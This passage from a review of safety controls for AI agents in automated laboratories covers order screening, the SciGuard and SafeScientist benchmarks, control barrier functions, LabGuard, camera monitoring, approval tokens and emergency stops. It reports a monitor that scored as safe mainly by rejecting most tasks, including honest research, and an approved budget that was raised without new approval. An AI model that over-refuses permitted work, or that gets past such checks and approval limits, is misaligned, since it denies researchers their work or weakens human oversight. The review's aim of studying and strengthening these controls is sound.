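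A longer record also contains more coincidences. Over several months, a busy toxicology group will look up many poisons and run many syntheses without any plan to combine them. The reviewer needs to know whether the steps serve one goal, and often someone in the field has to judge that.

### Which materials the experiment needs

An experiment that passes every earlier check may still need something the laboratory has to request from an outside supplier. The supplier can then examine the request without relying on the agent or the laboratory that uses it.

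Synthetic DNA is the best-known example. Researchers usually order it from companies that make it to a specified sequence. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If the sequence matches, staff can ask what the DNA is for before deciding whether to make it. Matching orders are often legitimate, since vaccine developers and diagnostic laboratories also need pieces of pathogen DNA.

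Much of this screening began as voluntary practice. Under a 2024 White House framework, people who spent federal research money were to buy from companies that screened their orders, but not every company had to screen. In May 2025 an executive order instructed the White House science office to revise or replace the framework, and members of Congress have introduced bills to make screening mandatory. The British government issued voluntary guidance in 2024. A laboratory that lets an AI agent place orders should therefore find out what its suppliers check rather than assume that the law requires them to screen.

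Supplier checks also work only if the laboratory orders its DNA. AutoDNA synthesises DNA on its own equipment, so a request might never reach a DNA company. This was not a concern in the storage demonstration, where each strand was eight letters long, far too short to encode anything harmful. A laboratory that can make much longer strands would have to screen the sequences itself before synthesis.

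### When a case should go to an expert

Software can settle the easy cases by approving routine experiments with familiar materials and blocking products on a list of prohibited weapons. The remaining cases need a domain expert, for example when a product is new, the purpose doesn't match the protocol, or a legitimate researcher wants to work with something dangerous.

Some screening software has a category for uncertain cases. The request checker in SafeScientist, a research system from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, can pass a request, reject it or attach a warning for research that is risky but still worth exploring (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, *SafeScientist*, 2025). In a laboratory with real equipment, a warning could be used to hold the experiment until an expert has looked at it.

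The number of cases that reach the expert depends mostly on how often the software flags harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. The software flags nine of the dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The expert receives about 209 cases, only nine of which are dangerous. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% would cut the workload almost in half, while catching the tenth dangerous request would add only one case.

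According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, research ethics boards may have to handle many more proposals once AI systems write them. Experts in the relevant fields are scarce, and a laboratory that sends them every proposal will either wait a long time or get hurried answers. An expert reviewing a flagged proposal needs to see the product, the full protocol, the requester's identity and the reason for the flag, as well as the agent's summary.

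### How SciGuard performed

A screening system can approve dangerous experiments or refuse safe ones, and a test that measures only one of these errors is easy to pass. A program that refuses every request would pass a test that counts only dangerous approvals, but nobody could do research with it.

He and colleagues tested how harmless and how helpful SciGuard's answers were. SciGuard is a language model that stands between users and scientific software. It can consult safety principles, chemical databases and legal documents to assess a request, and then answer it, ask for confirmation or refuse. The team sent it 432 risky questions and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1, for directly encouraging danger, to 5, for completely harmless. They also sent it 115 harmless questions and graded how helpful the answers were, with the lowest grade covering refusals and other failures to answer.

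| | Harmlessness on risky questions (1–5) | Helpfulness on harmless questions (1–5) | Harmless questions given the lowest helpfulness grade (%) | Correct answers on chemical safety facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciGuard, using GPT-4 | 5.00 | 4.7 | 0 | 90.0 |
| ChemCrow, using GPT-4 | 4.92 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 4.89 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 13B alone | 4.95 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 55.0 |

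SciGuard had the best score for harmlessness and apparently refused none of the 115 harmless questions. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false refusals could still be as high as about 2.6%. That is low for a research assistant, but it would be enough to keep an expert busy, as the example of the 10,000 requests shows.

SciGuard scored only 0.11 points higher than GPT-4 alone, because GPT-4 was already close to the maximum. Llama 2 13B, a small model with no added screening, was nearly as harmless as SciGuard and slightly more helpful, but it got 45% of the factual questions wrong. The helpfulness grade measured whether an answer was relevant and detailed, not whether it was correct. A model that gives confident wrong answers can therefore score well on both harmlessness and helpfulness, so the last column is needed to see what SciGuard adds.

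SciGuard also correctly answered 84% of 70 questions about laws and regulations, compared with 69% for GPT-4 alone. Without the ability to retrieve legal documents, it scored 64%. Retrieval made most models worse in LabSafety Bench, but documents often contain the answer to a question about a particular law and usually don't describe the hazards in a particular room.

GPT-4 graded the answers and was also the model inside SciGuard, which could have biased the grades. To check this, three people graded 60 answers from other systems and broadly agreed with GPT-4. All of these models are now old, and the questions tested conversation rather than experiments. He et al. also warn that SciGuard could restrict safe substances or miss hazardous ones.

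### How SafeScientist performed

SafeScientist has four monitors, which check the user's request, the agents' discussion, the use of scientific tools, and the finished paper. The last monitor can improve what the system publishes, but it runs too late to stop an experiment.

To test it, Zhu and colleagues wrote 240 high-risk tasks, 40 in each of six scientific fields. In a quarter, the user openly wants to do harm, and in another quarter, the request looks harmless but could serve a harmful purpose. The rest are honest requests that either might have unintended bad consequences or involve work that is dangerous to carry out. Another 120 tasks concern 30 simulated laboratory tools, with rules for which settings are unsafe.

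SafeScientist's main result is a 35% improvement in safety over two earlier AI research systems. This comes from 20 of the biology tasks, for which SafeScientist reviewed the literature and wrote a paper but ran no experiments. GPT-4o rated the safety of the results out of 5. The earlier systems both scored 2.45, and SafeScientist scored 3.30 without the monitor that checks requests.

With that monitor, the score rose to 4.83, but the system rejected 90% of the tasks, and every rejection automatically received a 5. The monitor made the system safer only by rejecting tasks. The two remaining tasks must have averaged about 3.3, the same as before, so they were apparently no safer.

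Rejecting a request may be right when the user wants to do harm, but half of the 240 tasks come from people with honest aims, and for some of these a good safety officer would ask for better precautions or a different method. In a test on what appears to be the full set, the monitor rejected 87% of the tasks, compared with 65% for GPT-4o alone. A perfect score of 100% would mean refusing a lot of legitimate research. The main text of the paper doesn't report how often the monitor refused harmless projects, so it is hard to know how it would affect an ordinary laboratory.

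The tool-use results are more relevant to laboratories. When users gave ordinary instructions, 43.3% of the agent's tool calls followed the safety rules without the monitor and 50.0% with it, a difference of eight tasks out of 120. When the instructions were malicious, the monitor raised the share from 5.8% to 47.5%. The monitor evidently stopped much of the deliberate misuse. But about half of the calls still broke a safety rule even when the user meant no harm, which is too many for a laboratory running real equipment.

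### Measuring both kinds of error

A single score can combine the two kinds of error if it is built carefully. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, uses the geometric mean of how well a model does on hazardous requests and on harmless ones:

score = √(share of hazardous requests refused × share of harmless requests answered)

A model that refuses everything scores √(1 × 0) = 0, and so does a model that answers everything. A model that handles 90% of hazardous requests and 90% of harmless ones correctly scores 0.90. One that refuses every hazardous request but answers only half of the harmless ones scores 0.71. An ordinary average would instead give 0.5 to a model that refuses everything.

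The benchmark also separates clean refusals from partial disclosures, in which a model reveals some of the relevant chemistry before refusing. A grader who looked only at the final sentence would count partial disclosures as successful refusals.

Weighting the two error rates equally is questionable for a laboratory. A false refusal wastes some of a researcher's time, whereas releasing a dangerous product could kill people, so a laboratory might accept many more false refusals than dangerous releases. It should at least see the two rates separately before choosing a system.

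### Testing the whole system

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found that a model that refuses harmful requests may stop refusing them once it is built into a scientific agent, so developers have to test the whole system and not just the model.

Some protection can also come from outside the model. Turner recommends a 2026 RAND report in which Barkan and colleagues explore whether software barriers could restrict AI agents' use of biological tools. Such a barrier could work even when the model has agreed to a harmful request. It would also have to let authorised scientists through, so it would still need a way to establish who is asking.

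Turner argues that biosecurity tests should let agents take actions as well as write text, and should measure whether screening correctly classifies risky experiments before they run. For a laboratory like AutoDNA, testers could disconnect the instruments and submit a mixture of routine, prohibited and ambiguous requests through the interface that customers use. They could count how many prohibited experiments would have run, how many routine ones would not have, and how many ambiguous ones reached a person qualified to decide.

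## Automatic checks on instruments and instructions

An experiment that passes screening can still contain a wrong setting or run into a fault on the bench. Laboratories use software and hardware to catch many of these problems without waiting for a person. Before a run, software can check the protocol's format and simulate the experiment. During the run, it can keep the instruments within fixed limits and monitor the room.

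The case for automatic checks is that language models miss hazards. *Safe-SDL* advises designers to assume that these models will always be unreliable and to build safeguards into the system around them. The paper gives the mathematics in detail but reports no measured results from a deployment of its own.

### Checking the written protocol

The simplest check is whether the instruments can carry out the instructions. Software compares each step with a description of the laboratory to confirm, for example, that the laboratory has the required device and that the requested temperature is within the device's range. This works only if the instructions are exact. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review, gives "heat gently" as an example of wording that software has to turn into a precise operation before anyone can check it.

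*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that writes protocols for EOS, a program that schedules and runs laboratory equipment. A scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and the agent drafts the steps. EOS then checks that the devices exist, that no steps depend on each other in a circle, and that values have the right units and fall within their permitted ranges. It returns all the errors together, and the agent revises the draft until it passes or the agent reaches its limit on reasoning steps.

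In 65 trials, all for one simulated laboratory, the agent wrote a correct colour-mixing protocol on the first attempt 63 times (97%). One failure was a missing line in a Python program, which EOS did not check. In the other, the agent left out the step of fetching a beaker before mixing the colours. Each remaining step was presumably valid on its own, but in a real laboratory the liquid might have spilled onto the bench.

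The 97% measures whether the protocols were valid. Angelopoulos and colleagues did not measure safety, and mixing virtual dyes offers few ways to hurt anyone. The figure is also due more to the model than to the checks, because EOS sent a draft back in only about one in ten runs of the main task. In a different simulated laboratory, the agent assumed that a balance did not need zeroing. A protocol based on that assumption would pass every check on structure and units but still give wrong weights.

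AutoLabs does a similar job for a real robot called Big Kahuna, which mixes, heats and stirs chemical samples at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), setting up an experiment on the robot can take weeks, because the knowledge is split between the scientist, who understands the chemistry, and the engineer, who understands the machine. AutoLabs uses several language-model agents to turn the scientist's request into steps for the robot.

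EOS uses ordinary code to enforce limits on settings, whereas AutoLabs includes the robot's limits in the instructions to the model. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AutoLabs* that the model may not comply, especially in long conversations, so a language model reviews the finished steps. When it checked for common mistakes one at a time from a list, the steps became more accurate. When it looked for mistakes of any kind, errors in the chemical amounts fell by at least 37%, but it also added needless steps, such as pouring in the water in several portions.

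Ordinary code then converts the steps into a file for the robot. Panapitiya and colleagues chose code for this because it made no errors in the conversion, whereas a language model might. But code can still give wrong results if its input is wrong. One AutoLabs tool calculates the concentration of a solution from its name, and in one experiment it used the wrong concentration because the agent had left the percentage out of the name. The agents also left out a necessary cooling step about half the time when the request did not mention it, and almost never when it did.

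Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the robot's software accepted the instructions for four of the five test experiments every time, with occasional problems in the fifth. The robot fully carried out two of the five. PNNL quotes the lead developer as saying that AutoLabs translated all five successfully, but the software can accept instructions that are missing a step.

AutoLabs still needs an expert, and a person has to check its steps before the robot runs them. In the tests, a systems engineer who knew the robot well made the protocols considerably more accurate, but overlooked missing stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. Three people without chemistry expertise got worse results than AutoLabs alone on the simpler experiments. They were told to answer its questions but not to correct its mistakes, so their results mainly show the effect of unclear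 answers. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that experts should concentrate on the design while automatic checks cover the procedural details. This seems sensible, since a fixed rule could easily catch a heated plate with no stirring speed.

### Simulating the run

A simulation can find mistakes that a check of individual steps misses, because it tracks what each step does to the contents of every container. AutoDNA's simulation, for instance, caught a measurement that came before the sample had arrived.

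*Safe-SDL* makes simulation part of a transaction, an idea from databases. When a bank moves money between accounts, its software either completes both halves of the transfer or cancels the whole thing, so that money never leaves one account without reaching the other. In a laboratory, the transaction would work like this:

1. The agent requests a change, such as heating a flask, and the software records the request and the reasons for it.
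2. The software reserves the equipment and materials so that no other program can use them, and reads the sensors.
3. It simulates the whole change, including the conditions along the way.
4. It tests the simulated results against the laboratory's limits.
5. If they pass, it sends the commands to the instruments, and it stops the run if the measurements depart too far from the prediction.
6. It confirms that the final state is the intended one and releases the equipment.

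If a step fails, the software cancels the transaction and logs what happened. A laboratory can't unmix two liquids the way a bank can reverse a payment, so the tests before execution matter more than the ability to cancel afterwards.

Simulating conditions throughout an experiment is important because the experiment can start and finish at safe temperatures and still overheat in between. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, an agent plans to add a catalyst all at once. The software rejects the plan because the simulation predicts that the reaction would release heat faster than the reactor could remove it. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst slowly, and the new plan passes.

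The prediction is only as accurate as the model that produces it. Simple models are accurate enough for robot movements and ordinary heating, and they run in less than a second. A new reaction is much harder to predict, because nobody may have measured how much heat it releases. *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions until someone has. These assumptions will slow down a laboratory whose purpose is to try new reactions, but without them the laboratory would rely on the simulation where it has the least data.

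The confirmation step can also go wrong. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended molecule. The instrument identified molecules by mass and could not tell the two apart, so the system recorded a success and carried on, ending up with a complex mixture. Adding a second instrument that worked on a different principle made the same mistake less likely.

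### Keeping a run within limits

Once the instruments are running, software can compare their state with a set of limits. *Safe-SDL* describes the state of the laboratory as a list of numbers, x, which includes temperatures, pressures, robot positions and amounts of material. The permitted region is

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

Each cᵢ stands for one limit and is zero or negative when the laboratory is within that limit. For a maximum temperature of 80 °C, c would be T − 80, where T is the temperature in °C. Other limits might keep a robot arm out of an area or keep incompatible chemicals out of the same container.

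It isn't enough to check whether the system is inside the region, because a flask at 79 °C that is heating quickly will soon be outside it. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a safety function, h(x), which is positive when the system is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. A controller then limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero at the boundary and grows with the distance from it. Far from the boundary, h can fall quickly, but the maximum rate decreases as the system gets closer, and at the boundary h cannot fall at all. If the system starts in a safe state and always obeys this condition, it stays safe.

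The controller can influence h only through its commands. Suppose the state changes as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, g(x) is its effect, and f(x) is what would happen without it. The condition becomes

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

where ∇h describes how h responds to small changes in the state. If every safe state has at least one available command that meets the condition, engineers call h a control barrier function.

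An agent may still ask for a command, u_AI, that breaks the condition. The controller replaces it with the closest command that doesn't:

u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖² while meeting the condition

If the agent's command is already safe, it goes through unchanged. The aim is to interfere with the experiment as little as possible.

An invented heater shows how this works. Its limit is 80 °C, so h = 80 − T. The command u is the heating rate in °C per minute, and nothing else changes the temperature. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition simplifies to

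u ≤ 0.5(80 − T)

At 70 °C, the heating limit is 5 °C per minute. If the agent requests 8, the controller reduces it to 5, but a request for 3 would go through. The limit falls to 1 at 78 °C and to zero at 80 °C. If the agent always requests more than the limit, the flask warms from 70 °C to about 74 °C in the first minute and about 79 °C after five minutes. It keeps approaching 80 °C but never exceeds it.

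The guarantee holds only if the equation describes the real equipment. Suppose a reaction in the flask adds another 2 °C per minute. The rule would then have to be u ≤ 0.5(80 − T) − 2, and the ceiling would reach zero at 76 °C. Above that temperature the flask would need cooling, so a heater alone could not meet the condition. If the engineers did not know about the reaction, the controller would keep applying the original rule and the flask could overheat.

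The controller must also act often enough. If it set the rate to 5 °C per minute at 70 °C and did not check again for three minutes, the flask would reach 85 °C.

Some processes are too fast or too violent to leave to software. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a heating method that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For such work it recommends equipment that can't store enough energy to do serious damage, and simple mechanical protection such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

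### When a sensor is wrong

The controller doesn't know the temperature of the flask, only what the thermometer reads. Suppose the thermometer on the invented heater reads 5 °C too low. The controller then applies its rule to T − 5 instead of T:

u ≤ 0.5(80 − (T − 5)) = 0.5(85 − T)

| True temperature (°C) | Faulty reading (°C) | Ceiling with a correct sensor (°C per minute) | Ceiling with the faulty sensor (°C per minute) |
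|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 78 | 73 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 75 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 85 | 80 | Cooling needed | 0 |

When the flask is actually at 80 °C, the controller still allows it to heat by 2.5 °C per minute. The reading levels off at 80 °C and the true temperature at 85 °C. The software has followed its rule, and the log contains no reading above the limit.

The same fault could get through several checks. *Safe-SDL* argues that an error would have to pass multiple independent layers of protection before it caused harm, but the layers are not independent if the simulation, the controller and the final confirmation all use the same thermometer. Comparing predictions with measurements, as *Safe-SDL* suggests, would help detect a sensor that drifts or fails suddenly. It might miss a constant error of 5 °C, because the reading would still rise at about the expected rate.

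Because sensors can fail, *Safe-SDL* recommends that independent sensors agree before the system does anything critical. A second thermometer would probably reveal the fault in the heater, unless it had the same error. The laboratory could also lower the limit to 75 °C, which would keep the true temperature at or below 80 °C as long as the sensor was never off by more than 5 °C. However, this would also prevent legitimate experiments between 75 °C and 80 °C. A separate switch that cuts the power at a set temperature would work even if the main sensor and the software both failed.

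Mathematical proof doesn't remove this problem. Engineers can prove that a small piece of control software always applies its rule correctly. *Safe-SDL* notes that such proofs usually cover only a small part of the code, and that the software that reads the sensors often gets only ordinary testing.

### Turning safety rules into checks

Most laboratory safety rules are sentences in manuals, so somebody has to convert them into a form that a controller can use. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this conversion. They collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, and reworded them to make 812 examples. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on these examples to fill in a form for each rule. The form lists the rule's type, the substances and actions it covers, the condition to test, the severity and the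 response. For a rule against mixing two chemicals, the response might be to block any transfer of one into a container that already holds the other.

The language model finishes its work before the robot starts. During the run, ordinary code checks each proposed action against the contents, volumes and temperatures of the containers, then allows, changes or blocks it. People can therefore inspect the checks in advance.

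In simulated laboratory tasks, 23.8% of runs had an unsafe event with LabGuard, compared with 39.5% when Qwen3-8B produced the checks before it had any training on the rules. Because both figures are for robots with checks, the difference shows the value of translating the rules more accurately, not the value of adding checks. Simple keyword matching did better than the untrained model, with unsafe events in 34.2% of runs. LabGuard also made fewer unnecessary interventions than the untrained model (6.2% compared with 11.3%), so it didn't become safer just by blocking more.

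Almost a quarter of the runs still had an unsafe event. A separate test with 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, helps to explain why. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios. When people filled in the forms, the checks caught 54, so LabGuard missed about 13 because of translation errors. It missed the other 16 because it had no suitable type of check. These included reactions that release heat, which the controller of the invented heater would also miss. Better language models could reduce the translation errors, but somebody would have to build the missing checks.

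Yang and colleagues also connected LabGuard to a trained robot controller in the simulator. LabGuard intervened in less than 0.5% of the controller's steps, and the robot completed its tasks at least as often as before. This suggests the checks would not interfere with ordinary work. The test is weaker evidence of safety, because LabGuard itself counted the violations, so the count excludes any it failed to detect.

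In a harder test with an independent count of violations, a poorly trained robot had to pour a liquid. LabGuard reduced the violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, and the part that limits the robot's movements contributed most. This part resembles a control barrier function, but it does not solve the optimisation problem that *Safe-SDL* describes, and Yang and colleagues do not claim the same guarantees. They warn that the results come entirely from simulation, without the sensor noise and calibration errors of a real laboratory.

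### Watching the room

Some emergencies are unrelated to the commands sent to an instrument, such as a person collapsing or a hotplate overheating while the robots work elsewhere. *Chemist Eye* describes a system of ordinary and infrared cameras that looks for people without lab coats, people on the floor and unusually hot equipment. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, interprets the ordinary camera images. The system can give a spoken warning, message staff, and stop mobile robots or move them out of the way.

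The developers tested the system with recordings from their laboratory in Liverpool and added simulated accidents and fires, because staging real ones near the robots would have been dangerous. They report success rates of 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding where the robots should go.

False alarms are a problem despite the 88% figure. In recordings with several people, the more accurate of the two vision-language models recognised 97% of the people who were down but also flagged 17% of those who were not. Since nearly everyone in a laboratory is upright nearly all the time, most of the alarms would be false. An older and much faster image-recognition program raised few false alarms but missed more than a third of the people who were down.

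The 95% success rate depends heavily on ordinary code. GPT-4o mini chose suitable positions for the robots in 38 of 40 trials, but code had already removed every position near the danger from its list of options. The developers gave two smaller models the same task with and without such a list. With only a map showing the fire, they succeeded in three to six trials out of ten, and some of their answers put robots too close to the fire. With the shortened list, they succeeded in eight to ten.

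All of these models are small or old, and newer ones would probably do better. The developers conclude that the models they tested cannot yet be trusted to make safety decisions alone, but could be useful for alerting people. They found a fixed rule more dependable, which stopped the robots every time the model noticed a missing lab coat.

Speed is another limitation. The infrared cameras can report a hot spot in about 0.3 seconds, but the smaller models often took 3 to 10 seconds to interpret an image, and a solvent fire can spread before a robot has moved. The developers therefore present Chemist Eye as an addition to smoke detectors, emergency switches and fire suppression, not a replacement for them.

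### Whether the limit is right, and whether to run the experiment

A controller can hold a flask below 80 °C without any information about why someone chose that limit. The heater's manufacturer may have set it without knowing what the flask would contain, and a mixture that breaks down at 60 °C would need a much lower limit. LabGuard has a similar weakness. It checks whether two chemicals are compatible by looking them up in a table, so it will pass a dangerous pair that nobody has entered.

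*Safe-SDL* would make safety engineers and compliance officers responsible for setting the limits, including those that come from fire codes and other regulations. They would need to know the chemistry as well as the equipment. They would also have to avoid limits so strict that they block many safe experiments and make the laboratory less useful. *Safe-SDL* suggests measuring how often the limits block safe experiments.

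It also proposes research into limits that adjust as the system gains experience. This could help a laboratory that starts with very cautious settings, but the data the system learns from has to be accurate. With the faulty thermometer, a hundred uneventful runs at a reading of 80 °C would look like evidence about 80 °C, although the flask was at 85 °C.

Even a correct limit does not determine whether the experiment should take place. *Safe-SDL* would add lists of permitted materials and block the synthesis of controlled substances, but a list of controlled substances has the same gaps as the lists used for screening. The other checks respond to temperatures, volumes, positions and the state of the room. An experiment that makes a new and dangerous substance at a moderate temperature, with the right volumes and no spills, could pass all of them.

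## Human approval of single steps and of whole campaigns

A person still has to decide whether to run an experiment. That person can approve every action, approve only actions above a certain level of risk, or approve the limits of a whole campaign once and let the agent work within them.

| | Every action | Actions above a risk threshold | Campaign limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approver sees | The next action and its settings | The exact settings of a risky action, with its hazards and side effects | The objective, methods, materials or samples, and budget |
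| What the software should record | Each request, who answered it and when | The approval and the exact settings it covers | The approved limits, every action taken under them and every later change |
| What should trigger a new approval | The next action | A change of settings or instrument, or a repeat of the action | A change to the limits, a new hazard, or a result nobody planned for |

### Approving every action

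EOS, the laboratory software described in the previous section, follows this rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues let its agent look up information without asking, but require the user's explicit approval for every operation that changes something. The user can inspect the protocol as a diagram of connected tasks and edit it by hand before agreeing to run it.

How much control approval gives depends on what counts as one action. The EOS agent can submit a single task, a full protocol or an entire optimisation campaign. A user who approves launching a campaign approves many experiments with one click, even though the rule requires approval for every change.

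In some systems, a person approves the work between stages instead. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes agents for computational research. In one mode, a person reviews the output of each stage, such as a literature review, and either lets the agents continue or sends the work back with notes. Notes would be useful in a physical laboratory too, because a plain refusal doesn't identify what the agent should fix. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, calls this general approach human-gated execution.

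In Google's automated biology laboratory, agents design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot and revise the designs. Researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot, according to 张 (2026) in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*.

Approving every action makes sense when there are few steps and mistakes are expensive, or when the equipment is new and nobody knows how the agent will behave. But a person who sees one step at a time can miss a plan that is dangerous only as a whole, like the three chemistry tool calls in *SciTrace*. A sample may also degrade, or a reaction may run too long, while the agent waits for approval.

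### Approving only the risky actions

King recommends explicit human authorisation for hazardous or irreversible actions. This works only if the software can identify those actions.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues' *LAP* (2026) proposes the Lab Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents and instruments that sorts operations into four safety classes. Emergency stops are always allowed, and routine, reversible work needs no approval. An operation that is costly, hard to reverse or uses up an irreplaceable sample needs either a fresh approval or a standing permission for that kind of work. Hazardous operations, such as those involving high voltage, radiation or robots moving near people, need a safety authority's approval every time, and the instrument must also report that its interlocks are in order.

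For a hazardous operation, the approval would work like this:

1. The agent submits the operation with all its settings.
2. The instrument's software puts the task on hold and asks for authorisation.
3. The safety authority sees the settings in readable form, along with the side effects and the type of hazard.
4. If they approve, they sign a digital token. It contains a short code computed from the instrument, the operation and the settings.
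5. The instrument's software computes the code again from the task it is about to run. If the two codes match, it runs the task and marks the token as used.

If the agent changed a temperature from 60 °C to 90 °C after the approval, the code would change and the token would no longer work. The agent couldn't use the token for a second run either.

The classification is the weak point, because the laboratory that owns an instrument assigns the classes and might label a hazardous operation as routine through carelessness or to save trouble. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the research community set a minimum class for each kind of operation. Even then, the class describes the operation and not the sample, and heating water is much less dangerous than heating a compound that might explode. LAP lets one instrument pass known facts about a sample to the next, such as that it reacts with air, but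 there may be no such facts for a new compound.

LAP is a design without a working implementation, so nobody has measured how many approvals it would require or how many hazards it would miss.

### The Toronto study

In November 2026 a group at the University of Toronto reported a campaign that ran after a single approval of its limits. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, by Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, describes a search for the oxidant and strength that would produce the most of a particular dye. The agent proposed a set of reactions, and experimental chemists reviewed it. People then prepared 28 small wells by hand, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each and four controls.

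The agent's main work began after the reactions had finished. It had to choose a well, submit it to an instrument that separates a mixture and measures the masses of its components, interpret the result, and decide what to measure next. Each measurement is called an injection.

The expert in charge made two separate decisions. The first was whether to approve the campaign limits, which the agent drafted from the expert's requirements. An approval card showed the objective, the wells the agent could use, the measurement method and the maximum number of injections. The second was whether to turn on a switch that allowed the agent to act. The expert could turn it off again at any point. Separating the decisions is useful because a good plan can be ready when it shouldn't be run, for instance while a technician is repairing the instrument.

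With both in place, the agent needed no further approval for individual measurements. The software compared each request with the approved limits and recorded every tool call, with its inputs and results. The agent had no authority to approve a campaign or change the limits.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the project's main chat room. The software refused or deferred 12 of them, or about 2.6%.

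| Reason for refusing or deferring | Requests | What could have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The expert had not yet enabled the agent | 1 | An injection without permission |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for the instrument |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | An endless loop of submissions |
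| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Paying for the same measurement twice |
| The queue was full | 1 | More runs than the instrument's queue could hold |

The refusal in the first row is the clearest case of a check protecting human authority. The agent responded well, posting its request in the chat room for the researcher to review. Nine of the other refusals only kept the queue in order. No submission used an unapproved method or exceeded the budget, so the campaign is weak evidence of how well the checks would restrain an agent that kept trying to exceed its limits.

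The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each submission had needed human approval, someone would have had to answer a request about every 39 minutes. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the campaign, so the checks had little or nothing to stop while the agent worked alone.

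Later checks supported the agent's conclusions. Three organic chemists independently reviewed its identification of the dye and found it consistent with the evidence. Chemists also confirmed its judgments about which measurements had failed. The team then made a pure sample of the dye, which gave the same signals, and the instrument maker's software picked the same best well. However, the experiment covered only one plate, with a single well for each condition.

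None of the software checks assessed chemical hazard, so they would have passed a dangerous mixture if it was in a permitted well and the agent used the approved method. The gap mattered little here because the reaction was already known and chemists had reviewed the design. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a hazard assessment from El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent, before the expert approves the limits.

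### How the budget changed without a new approval

The expert approved a limit of 20 injections. About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new number directly into the campaign record. From then on, the software enforced a limit that had never gone through the approval step.

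The change did no harm. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, which the original limit would also have allowed, and the person who wanted the change had the authority to make it. But the checks compared each request with whatever number was in the record, so a mistaken or unauthorised edit would also have changed the limit they enforced.

The new instruction also changed the task. The original aim was to find the best well with a limited number of measurements, and the agent's most important decision was which wells to skip. Once it had to measure all of them, it could choose only the order and which measurements to repeat.

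To test the agent's choice of wells, Liu and colleagues later ran it on the stored data in 23 simulated campaigns with different budgets. It typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, whereas a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. With a budget of eight or more, it always identified the best well. But in the one simulation with a budget of 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one only at the 21st injection. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a larger budget can change how an agent searches as well as how much it measures, so people approving an increase have reason to ask how the agent will use it.

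The budget also excluded some injections from the start. Before the expert approved the campaign, the agent had already submitted 11 single injections, which the switch alone allowed. Neither these nor one test injection of pure solvent counted towards the limit, so the total was 32 injections, although the approved budget was 20. This was acceptable for samples with plenty of liquid left, but an approver with a scarce sample would want a limit on total use.

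A proper amendment would show the approver the old and new limits side by side, with the reason for the change and the amount already used. The agent would keep to the old limit until the approver decided, and the record would keep both versions. LAP's codes could make this hard to bypass. If the approval contained a code computed from all the campaign limits, changing a limit from 20 to 30 would invalidate the approval, and the agent would have to wait for a new one. Lowering a limit should be easier, since it allows the agent to do less.

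### Emergency stops

The Toronto system has two controls for stopping the agent. A stop button cancels whatever the agent is doing at that moment. An emergency stop withdraws the agent's permission to act, blocks new submissions and prevents new results from restarting it until a person releases the stop. Nobody used either control during the campaign, so there is no evidence of how well they work in practice.

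The emergency stop also doesn't interrupt an injection that is already running. That is reasonable for a tiny sample in a measuring instrument, where finishing the run is probably safest, but an overheating reactor needs a stop that acts on the equipment itself.

LAP's emergency stop would halt the instrument immediately, regardless of who had reserved it. Almost anyone with current access could use it, even if their access covered only one kind of measurement. It makes sense to require less permission to stop an instrument than to start one, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm.

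Some stops are dangerous, though. For example, cutting the power to a hot reaction could also turn off its cooling or stirring. A laboratory has to decide in advance what a stop does to each piece of equipment, and then test it. Liu and colleagues list a related test as future work, in which a preset condition pauses the campaign until a person decides whether to resume. A laboratory could run such a test with only water in the wells.

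### Free conversation and strict execution

Scientists often work out what they want by talking it through, so an agent that refused to discuss anything outside the approved limits would be little help. Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues' *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (2026) therefore lets the model discuss and propose anything, but only a complete request that passes an automatic check can start a run.

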